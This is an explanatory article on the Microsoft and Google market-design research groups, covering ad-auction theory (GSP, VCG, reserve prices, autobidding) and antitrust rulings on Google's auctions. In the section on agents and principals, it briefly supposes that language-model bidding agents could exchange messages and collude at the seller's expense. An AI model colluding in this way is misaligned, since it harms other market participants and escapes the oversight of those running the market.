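# Economics and computation groups at Microsoft Research and Google Research, and their turn to language-model agents

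## The two groups and the ideas they work with

Microsoft Research and Google Research each employ economists and computer scientists who study markets that run on software, including auctions for advertising space, the pricing of computing power, and systems that match doctors to hospitals. Their field has several names, including economics and computation, algorithmic economics and algorithmic game theory. Its central subject is market design, the study of how to set a market's rules so that self-interested participants produce good outcomes. For a long time those participants were people and firms, some using simple bidding software. In the 2020s many of the researchers began to write about language models that bid, buy, sell and bargain on someone's behalf.

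The field developed alongside online commerce. Its scholarly society, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had "eCommerce" in its name until shortly before 2019. Nicole Immorlica, a Microsoft researcher and the group's incoming chair, told ACM (2019) that the members had renamed it "Economics and Computation" to reflect their wider interests.

### Microsoft's Economics and Computation group

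Microsoft's group works from two labs, in Cambridge, Massachusetts (the New England lab) and New York City. The New England lab is older, and its first economics postdocs arrived in 2009. The New York lab began in May 2012, when Microsoft (2012) announced it would open with 15 researchers under Jennifer Chayes, who already ran the New England lab. Three of the founders, the computer scientists David Pennock and John Langford and the sociologist Duncan Watts, came from Yahoo's research arm. Yahoo had announced 2,000 job cuts a month earlier, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Adds NYC Research Site Targeting Social Science Questions*, and the head of Yahoo Labs, Prabhakar Raghavan, had left for Google in March.

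Sources differ on how many of the 15 came from Yahoo. Daily Research News Online's *Microsoft Hires Yahoo! Researchers for New NYC Lab* (2012) put the figure at fourteen, while the psychologist Dan Goldstein, one of the founders, named eight founding members "so far" on his blog, Decision Science News. On either count, Microsoft hired a good part of a group that had already worked together at Yahoo, which also sold advertising by auction.

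At the end of the first year, Chayes sorted the founders by field. Five worked in economics (Pennock, Sébastien Lahaie, Justin Rao, David Rothschild and Giro Cavallo), five in computational and behavioural social science, three in machine learning and two in information retrieval. She also described their work with product teams. Rothschild and the Xbox Live team ran election polls that drew millions of responses, and Lahaie worked with the Online Services Division.

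As of September 2026, only three of the New York lab's founders, Goldstein, Jake Hofman and Rothschild, are still in Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* group. The group's people page lists sixteen people. Nine are researchers or economists who are not in training positions: Eleanor Dillon, Goldstein, Hofman, Immorlica, Sonia Jaffe, Brendan Lucier, Markus Mobius, Rothschild and Alex Slivkins. The others are one postdoc (Yifan Wu), four pre-doctoral assistants and two program managers.

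Some of the turnover is routine, since postdocs stay for one or two years. An earlier version of the group's page, Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* (2019), listed four in January 2026; Carolyn Tsao, Tao Lin and Lindsey Raymond were no longer on the list by September. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Glen Weyl are also missing, though Microsoft Research still listed both under "Algorithmic Economics" in New York in November 2025. People missing from the list may well still work at Microsoft.

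Immorlica joined Microsoft as a researcher in 2012, after a professorship at Northwestern University, and became a professor at Yale in 2025. Microsoft's *Nicole Immorlica* lists her as both a Yale professor and a Microsoft researcher. Lucier joined Microsoft as a postdoc in 2011 and stayed.

The group's stated purpose is to "design and build markets and platforms with robust and socially desirable properties". In her ACM interview, Immorlica said that product teams ask the researchers how a change in prices or targeting will affect sales. She had herself worked with teams on ad auctions for Bing (Microsoft's search engine), pricing for Azure (its cloud service) and marketing games on Xbox. The researchers model customers who act in their own interest, then design algorithms that "optimize Microsoft's objectives" given that behaviour. She also described questions with no product attached,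 such as how to pay people for their data and how to treat minority groups fairly. The same people often do both kinds of work.

### Google's Market Algorithms team

Google's counterpart puts the company's business first. The team's mission is to "analyze, design, and deliver economically and computationally efficient marketplaces across Google", and its research, according to Google Research's *Market algorithms*, serves "Ads and other market-based products". Seven of its eight research themes concern advertising: ad exchanges, display ads, auctions linked over time, advertisers' budgets, the matching of ads to viewers, tools for running campaigns, and the pricing of ad space. The eighth, "incentive-aware learning", is a general theme about machine learning on data from people who care how the algorithm uses that data and may therefore distort what they report.

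The dated papers featured on that page are from 2018 and 2019, so it is a better guide to the team's origins than to its present work. Market Algorithms is part of a larger organization, Algorithms and Optimization, alongside teams for graph mining (finding structure in very large networks) and large-scale optimization. Google Research's *Algorithms & optimization* lists Search, YouTube, Play and Cloud, as well as Ads, among the products that benefit from this work. Vahab Mirrokni leads these teams and now also co-leads data work for Google's Gemini models. He joined Google in 2008 after jobs that included a research position at Microsoft.

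An early statement of what the team meant to study comes from a workshop at Google on January 7, 2009. Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan (2009), in *Market Algorithms and Optimization Meeting*, reported four topics from the morning's talks by Google researchers:

- **Budgets.** Advertisers who bid in auction after auction can spend only so much in total. The researchers took it that a truthful mechanism, one in which nobody gains by misreporting, is impossible here, and asked which other property to aim for.
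- **Bidding strategies.** Bidding the same amount on every keyword has some good properties. What should an advertiser do who has another goal, or more detailed ways to bid?
- **Dynamics.** When many advertisers keep adjusting their bids in response to one another, where do the bids end up?
- **Reservations.** How should a seller price advertising space in advance, and what happens if it cannot deliver?

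The academic guests spoke in the afternoon. Bobby Kleinberg of Cornell analysed the equilibria that arise when selfish players use particular learning algorithms, and Silvio Micali of MIT showed how to design certain auctions when bidders may collude. Immorlica, then at Northwestern, was in the audience. The meeting became a series, with a third workshop in 2012.

Learning players and collusion were thus on the programme long before anyone could have a language model make a purchase for them. Researchers who later took up such questions about AI agents may simply have carried on with what they knew. Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan also wrote that some of the basic problems of Google's ad systems were among the hardest research problems in the field. They were Google employees writing on a company blog, so they had good reason to say this, and Google's research managers used the same meeting to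 present the company's research awards. Still, if they were even roughly right, a 2009 paper on budgets served both the business and its author's scholarly career, and one cannot tell from its topic alone which mattered more.

### Neighbouring groups

Several other groups at the two companies work on similar questions, so "Microsoft" or "Google" on a paper is not enough to place it.

Microsoft founded **AI Frontiers** in October 2023 as a lab inside Microsoft Research. The lab had no single location and focused on building models and software agents. Its releases include AutoGen, a framework in which several agents work together, and Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents act for customers and businesses. In September 2026 the lab moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division (Microsoft Research, *AI Frontiers*). Langford, one of the three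 founders from Yahoo, had helped create the lab. His *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) describes a lab of about 50 people whose interest in research did not fit a division focused on scale, and reports that he has left. This is one departing leader's view, but the date of the move is not in dispute. Papers that AI Frontiers published before the move are Microsoft Research papers, though not necessarily from the economics group.

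The **Office of the Chief Economist** is Microsoft's in-house economics department. Under Michael Schwarz, it forecasts demand, advises on the prices of products such as Azure and Windows, and designs marketplaces; it also handles antitrust questions, according to Microsoft's *Michael Schwarz*. The office overlaps with the research group. Microsoft Research's staff page *Microeconomics* (2015, last revised in February 2026) includes economists from both, and places Jaffe under the Chief Economist although she is also on the research group's September list. Schwarz ran economics research at Yahoo, then spent six years at Google, where he became chief economist of its cloud business. His predecessor, Preston McAfee, also worked at Google before joining Microsoft. Microsoft and Google, like Yahoo before them, have drawn on the same small pool of people, so they may well ask similar questions.

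**Google DeepMind** is a separate laboratory from Google Research. It has its own game theory researchers, many of whom come from work on programs that learn to play games such as Go and Stratego. Their methods overlap with those of Market Algorithms, but they start from learning programs and are not specifically responsible for Google's auctions. In all these cases, the affiliations listed on a paper are the best evidence of which group its authors belonged to when they wrote it.

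### Mechanisms, truthfulness and welfare

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. The sealed-bid second-price auction is a simple example and the starting point for much of the field. Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three bidders want a single item that is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C, and each knows only their own value. If all three bid their own value, A wins and pays $7, gaining $3, while B and C pay and gain nothing. The table shows what happens when one of them bids a different amount and the other two still bid their own value.

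| Departure | Winner and price | Gain to the bidder who departed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A pays $7 | – |
| A bids $8 | A pays $7 | $3, as before |
| A bids $6 | B pays $6 | $0 instead of $3 |
| B bids $9 | A pays $9 | $0, as before |
| B bids $12 | B pays $10 | a loss of $3 |
| C bids $11 | C pays $10 | a loss of $6 |

In a second-price auction, a bidder never gains by bidding anything other than their true value. If a bidder values the item at *v* and the highest bid among the others is *p*, winning gains them *v* − *p* and losing gains them nothing. Their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. A bid of *v* wins when *v* is above *p*, where winning is profitable, and loses when *v* is below *p*, where winning would cost more than the item is worth. When the two are equal, winning and losing are equally good. Bidding *v* therefore gives the best available result in every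 case, and the bidder doesn't need to know or guess *p*. The auction is a truthful mechanism, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting what they want.

By contrast, in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, A would want to bid slightly more than $7 and would have to guess B's bid. If A guesses too low, B wins the item.

Welfare is the total value that participants get from an outcome. Here it is $10, the value of the item to A. The $7 payment does not change it, because the seller receives what A pays. Consumer welfare counts only the buyers' value minus what they pay, which is $3. The seller's and buyers' interests diverge once the seller can set a reserve price, a minimum below which the item stays unsold. With a reserve of $9, A still wins but pays $9, so welfare remains $10 and consumer welfare falls to $1. With a reserve of $11, nobody buys and welfare is zero. A seller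 who does not know the bidders' values has to weigh a higher price against the risk of no sale. Schwarz's best-known project at Yahoo was a set of algorithms for reserve prices in search advertising, which had a noticeable effect on Yahoo's earnings, according to Microsoft's biography of him.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Truthful bidding by all three is an equilibrium, and an unusually strong one, because each bid is best whatever the others do. There are other equilibria, such as B bidding $20 while A and C bid nothing, in which case B gets the item free. A could win only by bidding over $20, and would then pay $20 for something worth $10 to A, so A has no reason to change its bid. The item goes to B even though A values it more, and welfare is $7 when it could have been $10. To judge how well a market works,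 one therefore has to ask which equilibrium the participants will reach and how much value they lose there, not just whether an equilibrium exists.

The guarantee of truthfulness also has limits, two of which were subjects of the 2009 workshop. First, it applies only to a bidder acting alone. If A and B agree that B will stay away, A pays C's $4 instead of $7, and the two can share the $3 that the seller loses. Second, it covers only a single sale. Suppose the seller offers two such items one after the other, A wants both, and B and C want one each. Without a budget, A can bid truthfully, win both items at $7 each, and gain $6. With a total budget of $7, a truthful A wins the first item at $7, has nothing left for the second, and gains only $3. If A instead hides what the first item is worth to it by sitting out that sale, B wins it and leaves, and A buys the second item at C's $4, gaining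 $6.

These ideas also apply where no money changes hands. Immorlica's work with Mohammad Mahdian, which she explained to ACM, studies systems like the one that matches medical graduates with hospitals in the United States. Both sides rank each other, and an algorithm finds a stable match, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. One side can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking, in extreme cases getting its best option instead of its worst. The two researchers showed that ranking truthfully is the sensible choice in large markets where preferences have a lot of randomness and each doctor ranks only a handful of hospitals. Much of the field's work is finding out when a rule that fails in theory can still work in a real market.

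### Agents and principals

Economists often call any self-interested decision-maker an agent. In AI, the word has a second meaning. Ece Kamar, who headed AI Frontiers, says in Microsoft's *Decoding agents* that an AI agent "uses AI to execute tasks and take action on your behalf". A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions such as searching, messaging or paying on someone's behalf. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Economists have long studied what goes wrong between principals and human agents, for instance when an employee knows more than the employer and wants something different.

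Alignment means making an AI system do what the people it serves want, including when it deals with others whose interests differ. Truthful auction rules do not ensure this. In the auction, A might have a language-model agent bid, telling it in ordinary words what the item would be used for. If the agent concludes that the item is worth $6 to A and honestly bids $6, B wins and welfare drops from $10 to $7. The rules worked as designed, but a mistake happened between A and the agent. The auctioneer cannot see that mistake, and the proof of truthfulness does not cover it because it assumes that the bidder knows the value.

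Perfectly loyal agents can cause a different problem. If A's agent and B's agent can exchange messages, they too can make the deal at the seller's expense, and each would serve its principal well by doing so. A designer who aligns each agent with its principal's wishes therefore has not yet ensured good outcomes for everyone in the market.

Another difficulty is that Microsoft and Google can each run an auction, build the model that bids in it and sell the computing power for both, which would give them a stake in every part of the arrangement. Their economists had tools for some of these difficulties, developed largely for advertising, but were far too few to work on them all. Which problems about AI agents did these groups take up, and why?

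## How selling ads set the research agenda

Google depended on revenue from ads, which it usually sold by auction. In June 2008 a dozen of its theorists wrote in *Theory Research at Google* that this "calls for research in economic and game theory of auctions" (Aggarwal, Ailon and colleagues, 2008). They worked closely with engineers, so practical needs motivated many of their projects and a solution could affect the business quickly. In game theory, they studied search auctions, the behaviour of the users who see the ads, advertisers' budgets, and the advance reservation of ad space. Google's workshop the following January also covered budgets and reservations.

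### The generalized second-price auction

A page of search results has room for several ads, and ads near the top get more clicks. In a generalized second-price auction (GSP), each advertiser bids a single price per click for a keyword, and the search engine lists the ads from the highest bid to the lowest. When someone clicks an ad, its advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) puts Google's 2005 revenue at $6.14 billion and attributes more than 98 percent of it to GSP auctions.

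Engineers arrived at this rule by fixing an earlier one. Overture, which Yahoo later bought, began selling clicks by auction in 1997 and charged each advertiser the amount it bid. Suppose A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and two slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. B bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, A bids $2.02 to stay on top, B answers with $2.03, and so on. At about $3, B does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot, and the bids start to climb again. Advertisers therefore had reason to pay for robots that changed their bids constantly. If A alone had a fast robot, the search engine could end up earning little more than $2 a click, however much A and B valued the clicks. In February 2002 Google introduced a system in which the winner of a slot pays only enough to stay above the next advertiser, and Overture followed.

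GSP isn't truthful when there is more than one slot, although it resembles the second-price auction. Edelman and colleagues showed this by changing the number of clicks in the example to 200 and 199, so that the two slots are almost equally good. If everyone bids truthfully, A pays $4 a click for the top slot and gains (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If A bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click, and gains (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592, almost $400 more.

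The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) restores truthfulness by charging each advertiser for the harm its presence does to the others. Without A, B would move up and get one more click, worth $4, and C would get the second slot's 199 clicks, worth $398. A therefore pays $402.

| Rule | A's bid | A's slot | A's total payment | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | $10 (truthful) | Top | $800 | $1,200 |
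| GSP | $3 | Second | $398 | $1,592 |
| VCG | $10 (truthful) | Top | $402 | $1,598 |
| VCG | $3 | Second | $398 | $1,592 |

In its advertising material, Google cited William Vickrey, who had analysed the second-price auction, and told customers that its "unique auction model uses Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". Edelman and colleagues quoted this line and pointed out that the generalised second-price auction (GSP) is not the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG).

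To work out what advertisers would bid, the three economists imagined a clock on which the price per click rises from zero. Each advertiser's bid is the price at which it drops out. C drops out at $2, its full value. B can then take the second slot at $2 a click and gain (4 − 2) × 199 = $398, or stay in and hope for the top slot. The top slot is worth the same to B when (4 − *p*) × 200 = 398, which gives *p* = $2.01, so B drops out there. A then pays $402 for the top slot and B pays $398 for the second. These are exactly the VCG payments, although B has bid just over half its value. Edelman and colleagues proved that this game has only one equilibrium in continuous strategies, which always produces the VCG payments.

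Edelman and colleagues also looked for bids at which the GSP auction could settle. In a "locally envy-free" equilibrium, no advertiser would want to swap places and payments with the advertiser just above. There can be many such equilibria, and the one with VCG payments is the best for advertisers and the worst for the search engine. In theory, then, GSP would earn search engines at least as much as VCG once bids had settled. They suggested that Google and Yahoo might also have stayed with GSP because VCG is hard to explain to customers and because revenue would fall if advertisers were slow to raise their bids after a switch.

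The companies held most of the data needed to test whether bids do settle. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, found the same equilibria independently and published his analysis in 2007. He reported that they described the prices in Google's auction reasonably well, but outsiders could not easily check this because he used Google's own records. Other researchers, including Edelman and Ostrovsky in a separate paper, had found that bids and rankings kept fluctuating.

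Schwarz, too, worked for a company that sold ads this way, at Yahoo Research, while Edelman was at Harvard and Ostrovsky at Stanford. When Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) first circulated the paper, they thanked David Pennock and Yahoo "for data and advice". Edelman, like Pennock and Schwarz, later worked at Microsoft. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (2007), the version in the *American Economic Review*, won a Game Theory Society prize in 2013 for the best paper of the previous decade joining game theory and computer science. It also won a "test of time" award from that field's own society in 2018. Young researchers could see that they might build a career on studying ad auctions.

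Google's version of GSP also multiplies each bid by a quality score, originally the estimated chance that a user will click on the ad, and ranks the ads by the result. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place. Suppose A bids $4 with a score of 1 and B bids $3 with a score of 2. B ranks first, with 6 to A's 4, and pays 4 ÷ 2 = $2 a click. The scores therefore affect the price as well as the order. By 2006 Google had moved from simple click rates to a less transparent formula. Researchers are still working on scoring. A new advertiser has no record of clicks, so the platform has to show its ads for a while to find out how good they are. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies how much of this exploration a search engine should do.

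### Reserve prices

GSP determines how advertisers' bids become prices, but the search engine also chooses a minimum. The theory of the best reserve price is older than search advertising, and a single-item auction is enough to explain it. Suppose a seller raises the reserve slightly, by *e*. The seller gains *e* when exactly one bidder is above the reserve, because that bidder then pays the reserve itself. The seller loses the whole sale when the highest bidder falls in the narrow gap between the old reserve and the new one. Both events require all the other bidders to be below the reserve, so the number of bidders affects the gain and the loss in the same proportion and cancels out. The best reserve *r* satisfies

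*r* = (1 − *F*(*r*)) ÷ *f*(*r*),

where *F*(*r*) is the chance that a bidder's value is below *r* and *f*(*r*) is how densely values cluster there. If every value from $0 to $10 is equally likely, the best reserve is $5, whether there are two bidders or two hundred. Edelman and Schwarz, in *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment*, showed that the search engine's best reserve is likewise independent of the number of bidders when it is selling several slots.

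Schwarz and Ostrovsky then tested the idea on Yahoo's live auctions. They set reserves according to the theory in a randomly selected treatment group and left them at the old level of 10 cents in a control group (their description is quoted in the post *Reserve prices in ad auctions*, 2010). Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) reported in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* that revenue rose substantially, as the theory predicted. Because they assigned the new reserves at random, this is good evidence that the reserves caused the increase.

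It is weaker evidence about whether the market worked better. A higher reserve price can move money from advertisers to the search engine, or stop a sale. It can also help users. Susan Athey, an economist who had advised Microsoft, plotted the search engine's revenue, advertisers' gains and users' gains against the reserve in slides for the American Antitrust Institute (2018). Raising the reserve removes some ads and at first lets better unpaid results appear. The reserve that is best for users may not be the one that earns the most revenue.

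The draft describing the experiment is dated December 2009. The *Journal of Political Economy* published Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) nearly fourteen years later, by which time Schwarz was at Microsoft.

Google's researchers studied a more detailed version of the problem, in which each bidder has its own reserve. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compared two ways of applying such reserves. Suppose A bids $10 with a reserve of $12, and B bids $7 with a reserve of $5. With "lazy" reserves, the seller first picks the highest bidder, A, and then sells nothing because A's bid is below its reserve. With "eager" reserves, the seller first removes A, and B buys the item for $5.

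Eager reserves always give higher welfare, but finding the best ones is NP-complete, so no known method is fast enough in every large case. Lazy reserves are easy to optimize. They also suit internet companies, which test a change on part of their traffic and compare the results. A lazy reserve for bidder A affects only the sales in which A is the highest bidder, so the company can test it separately. The same test gives the wrong answer for an eager reserve, because changing A's reserve can also change what bidder B wins and pays. In this case, the needs of a live ad system affected which auction properties the researchers thought worth proving.

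### Auctions linked over time

An ad exchange, where publishers sell space on their pages to advertisers, may run repeated auctions with the same buyers. A seller who links these auctions can do better than one who treats each separately. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field*, Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2018) tried to make this idea simple enough for a working exchange. All four authors were at Google at the time, one as an intern.

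The method starts from a second-price auction with reserves and offers buyers lower reserves in return for a fee. Take one buyer whose value for each ad space is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and a seller with a reserve of $5. The buyer purchases half the time and gains $1.25 per auction on average, while the seller earns $2.50. With no reserve, the buyer would gain $5 on average. The seller can therefore drop the reserve and charge a fee of $3.75, which leaves the buyer's average gain at $1.25. Every space now sells, and welfare rises from $3.75 to $5, with all of the increase going to the seller.

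Few advertisers would pay a large fee before seeing what they were buying. The seller therefore keeps a "bank account" for each buyer, a running tally of the buyer's gains from earlier auctions, and never charges a fee larger than the balance. If the balance doesn't cover the full fee, the buyer gets a smaller discount. A buyer who bids truthfully cannot end up with a loss over the whole sequence. Buyers also gain nothing by distorting today's bid to build up a larger balance, because the fee always cancels the average benefit of the discount.

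The guarantee depends on the seller knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. If they actually range only from $0 to $8, removing the $5 reserve is worth about $3.44 to the buyer, who still pays $3.75 and so loses 31 cents per auction on average. Mirrokni and colleagues called such a loss "regret", meaning what the buyer could have gained by refusing the discounts. They proved that expected regret is at most the number of auctions, times a cap on the balance, times the relative error in the fee. A seller can therefore limit regret by keeping the cap low.

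Mirrokni and colleagues tested their auction on recorded bids, although the title suggests a live experiment. They took two days of bids by five large buyers on a major ad exchange, estimated the distribution of the buyers' values from the first day, and simulated the auction on the second. The baseline in each case was a second-price auction with the reserve price that would earn the most from a single buyer.

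| Version of the auction | Revenue | Welfare | Buyers' gains | Regret, as a share of buyers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts down to a zero reserve, high cap | +150% | +41.9% | −12.0% | 12.7% |
| Discounts of up to 75%, low cap | +17.2% | +5.04% | −1.01% | 0.19% |

Buyers lose a little even in the cautious version, since their rivals also get discounts and win more often. Mirrokni and colleagues noted that a seller could leave buyers better off by starting from slightly lower reserve prices, so the seller decides how to divide the gain.

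The simulation also assumed that buyers would bid as they had before, which is doubtful when the rules change. One of the 2019 papers that Google Research features, on predicting what advertisers will do, criticizes simulations in general for missing advertisers' responses. The percentages are better read as a sign that the method was worth trying than as a forecast of earnings. *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, published the theory behind the method in *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design*, by Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2020).

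### Autobidding

Most of this theory assumes that a bidder wants the largest possible difference between value and payment. Many advertisers instead give software a goal, such as "get as many sales as possible, as long as they bring in at least $3 for every $1 spent", and the software bids for them in each auction. This is called autobidding, and Google offers its own autobidding tools to the advertisers in its auctions.

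The software has a well-defined problem. Let *v* be the value of each ad to the advertiser, *p* its price, and *T* the target return. The software chooses which ads to buy so as to

maximize the sum of *v*, subject to: the sum of *v* is at least *T* times the sum of *p*.

There may also be a budget. The software does not try to save money beyond what the target requires.

This is why truthful bidding is no longer the best strategy. Suppose two ads are each worth $10 to an advertiser, other bidders' highest bids for them are $4 and $14, and the target is to get back at least what it spends (*T* = 1). In a second-price auction, truthful bidding wins only the first ad. But buying both would bring $20 of value for $18, which still meets the target. The software should therefore bid more than $14 for the second ad, even though it is worth only $10. An ordinary bidder would regret paying $14 for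 it, but the software is set to maximize value.

If *m* measures how tightly the target binds, buying an ad is worthwhile when *v* + *m*(*v* − *Tp*) is at least zero, that is, when *p* is no higher than *v* × (1 + *m*) ÷ (*mT*). In a second-price auction the bid does not affect the price, so the software's best bid is this maximum, which it finds by multiplying every value by the same number. *Autobidding with Constraints*, a 2019 paper on Google Research's list, generalizes this result, showing that such a bidding formula is optimal if and only if the underlying auction is truthful in the ordinary sense. Truthfulness is still useful to the programmer, but it no longer means that bids reveal values, and it does not ensure that the advertiser will tell the software its real target.

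Evidence that buyers behave like this came from an experiment on Google's ad exchange, AdX, that varied reserves at random. *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) reports that a significant set of buyers lowered their bids when the reserve rose, which classical theory gives them no reason to do. A target return explains this behavior. If a new reserve raises the price of the first ad in the example from $4 to $8, buying both ads would cost $22 for $20 of value, so the buyer lowers its bids to avoid winning the second. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports another field experiment, at a major publisher, in which reserves raised revenue by 35 percent compared with having none. There the advertisers appeared to need a minimum number of ad views. In both cases, the researchers built a new model of a bidder after market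 data showed that the standard one was incomplete.

The 2019 paper proves that when every advertiser uses such software, an equilibrium exists in general settings, and the advertisers together get at least half the value that a central planner could give them. Nearly half can be lost. Suppose one ad slot is worth $10 to A and nothing to B, a second is worth $1 to A and $10 to B, and each advertiser wants at least as much value as it spends. A gets the first slot free because B doesn't want it, so A can overpay for the second and still meet its target. A's software multiplies its values by 12 and bids $12 for the second slot, while B's software bids $10. A wins and pays $10, which gives it $11 of value in total. B would have to pay $12 to win a slot worth $10 to it. The total value is $11, but it would be $20 if B got the second slot.

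Autobidding raises the seller's total revenue in this example to $10, from the $1 that B would have paid for the second ad with truthful bids. One example doesn't prove that autobidding usually raises revenue, but it shows that autobidding can move revenue and welfare in opposite directions.

Autobidders were software agents acting for principals years before language models could make purchases, so ad researchers had already met several of the difficulties of delegation. A principal may state a goal that leaves out something it cares about, such as saving money. Even when each agent serves its own principal faithfully, the group can still do badly. The company that runs the market may also supply the agent. In the 2006 account of GSP, by contrast, bidding robots worked for advertisers and needed the search engine's permission. Edelman and colleagues thought search engines would be unlikely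 to allow strategies that let advertisers collude. Researchers later asked about collusion among learning programs in general.

Microsoft's researchers also studied bidders that learn. In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis of Microsoft Research, Denis Nekipelov of the University of Virginia and Éva Tardos of Cornell published a way to infer what an ad is worth to an advertiser without assuming the market is in equilibrium. They assumed only that the advertiser learns well enough from past results not to keep missing a better bid, and applied the method to data from Bing. The paper won a best paper award at the field's main conference.

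An autobidder is a far simpler agent than a language model. Its goal is a formula with one or two numbers, and its only action is a bid, so theorists can prove what it will do. This simplicity helped Google's researchers when they turned to ads inside AI answers, but it does not hold when the principal gives instructions in ordinary words.

### What two courts found about Google's auctions

The models described above have a single auctioneer. Two American antitrust cases were about what happens when advertisers and publishers have few alternatives.

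In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also found that Google had raised text-ad prices by adjusting "pricing knobs" in its auction system, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. He treated Google's ability to do this with little concern for rivals as evidence of monopoly power.

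One of the settings was "squashing", which narrows the gap between the ads' predicted click rates before the auction ranks them. In the earlier example, B had a quality score of 2, A had a score of 1, and B paid $2 a click. If Google replaces each score with its square root, B's falls to about 1.41 and A's stays at 1. B still ranks first with the same bid, but now pays about $2.83 a click. Another setting sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when they were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid more.

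Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock had published an analysis of squashing in 2007, when both were at Yahoo. Athey cites their work under "tradeoffs between efficiency and revenue" in her slides for the American Antitrust Institute, where she also warns that price changes are harder to measure when algorithms set individual prices. Advertisers could learn from the published theory how squashing works and that it could raise revenue, but not when Google was adjusting it or by how much. That information came out through internal documents and testimony. Litigation of this kind gives a company another reason to be careful about what its researchers publish.

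At trial, Google argued that prices had risen because its ads had improved, and that advertisers could also spend their money on sites such as Amazon and Facebook. After the ruling, it said that it would appeal, and that the decision recognized its search engine as the best but penalized Google for making it easy to reach. Improving ads can raise both prices and advertisers' gains, so a rise in the price per click proves little by itself. The judge also relied on other evidence, including Google's own studies of how much further prices could rise. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

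The ad-technology case concerned the market for ad space on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the software publishers use to manage their ad space and the exchanges where they sell it, and had unlawfully tied its own versions together. Google's exchange, AdX, had kept its fee at about 20 percent for years. Google had given AdX a "last look", which let it see the best rival bid before deciding whether to beat it. In 2019 Google stopped publishers from setting a higher reserve price for AdX than for other exchanges.

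This last finding fits the theory especially poorly. In the papers on reserve prices, the seller chooses the reserve. On Google's exchange, the publishers were the sellers, and the intermediary restricted their choice of reserve. A model that treats the exchange as the seller cannot capture the conflict between the exchange and the publishers.

Google said it had won half the case, because the judge had rejected the claims about its advertiser tools and past acquisitions, and that it would appeal the other half. It said publishers had many options and chose its tools because they were simple, affordable and effective. As a remedy, the Justice Department asked for the sale of AdX, while Google proposed making its tools work better with competitors' tools.

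The rulings show that the platform's power over its customers was a major economic question about these auctions, and the studies described here mostly left it out. Neither ruling was about the researchers or shows that a published paper led to a particular pricing decision.

### Microsoft's list of contributions

Microsoft's ad business was much smaller, and the company's economists did more varied work. When Microsoft hired Preston McAfee as chief economist in 2014, his duties included designing marketplaces for advertising and apps, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Hires Former Google Exec as Chief Economist* (2014). The research group says in Microsoft Research's *Projects* that it has worked with product teams to shape how Microsoft uses data in business strategy, sells ads, sources news and matches employees to roles.

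The page lists four projects that affected the business:

- ALICE combines machine learning with econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. Its aim, according to Microsoft Research's *Automated Learning and Intelligence for Causation and Economics*, is to automate economic decisions by working out what causes what.
- The Market Design Center applies the theory of incentives and matching to online platforms.
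- Project Ratio tracks how news is produced, distributed and read, and what effect it has.
- A company-wide initiative on the future of work began with remote work, moved on to hybrid work, and now studies how AI changes working practices.

Some of the Market Design Center's work was far from advertising. Each year Microsoft assigns its sales and support staff to business customers, across many roles, regions and types of account. Microsoft Research reports that the center worked with another team at the company to design and implement an algorithm for these assignments, and also lists research on contracts that pay landowners to plant trees.

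These are a company's descriptions of its own successes, without figures for money earned or saved. Still, they suggest that ads were one application among several at Microsoft, whereas ads dominated the Google team's themes. The Microsoft group's academic papers were often more general. Several auction papers on Microsoft Research's list for the 2015 conference where the Bing paper won its award have titles that name no product, such as *Simple Auctions with Simple Strategies*.

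Advertising could still influence such work through data. Microsoft's postdocs have no corporate duties, but Microsoft Research offers them access to company data. It lists online ad auctions first among its examples, which also include Xbox use, web browsing and employee behaviour. Few places were better for a young economist who wanted to test a theory of bidding on a very large market.

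## What researchers are rewarded for and may publish

### Hiring and the choice of project

Microsoft hires young economists on terms similar to a university's. Microsoft Research's *Post Doc Researcher* (2025), a job notice for economists, offers one or two years with "no corporate work responsibilities" and lets postdocs define their own agenda together with other researchers. Postdocs can put their ideas into products but don't have to. Applicants must explain how their work would benefit from being at Microsoft and how it helps society.

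In a job notice titled *Research Scientist, Market Algorithms*, which job sites carried in 2024 and 2025, Google expects new staff to publish at top conferences and also to "deliver research all the way to impact" with product teams. They should "understand important problems in practice and model theoretically", which is a fair description of Google's earlier papers on autobidding.

| Term | Microsoft postdoc in economics | Google research scientist, Market Algorithms |
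|---|---|---|
| Length | One to two years | Full-time, no end date given |
| Product work | None required | Part of the job |
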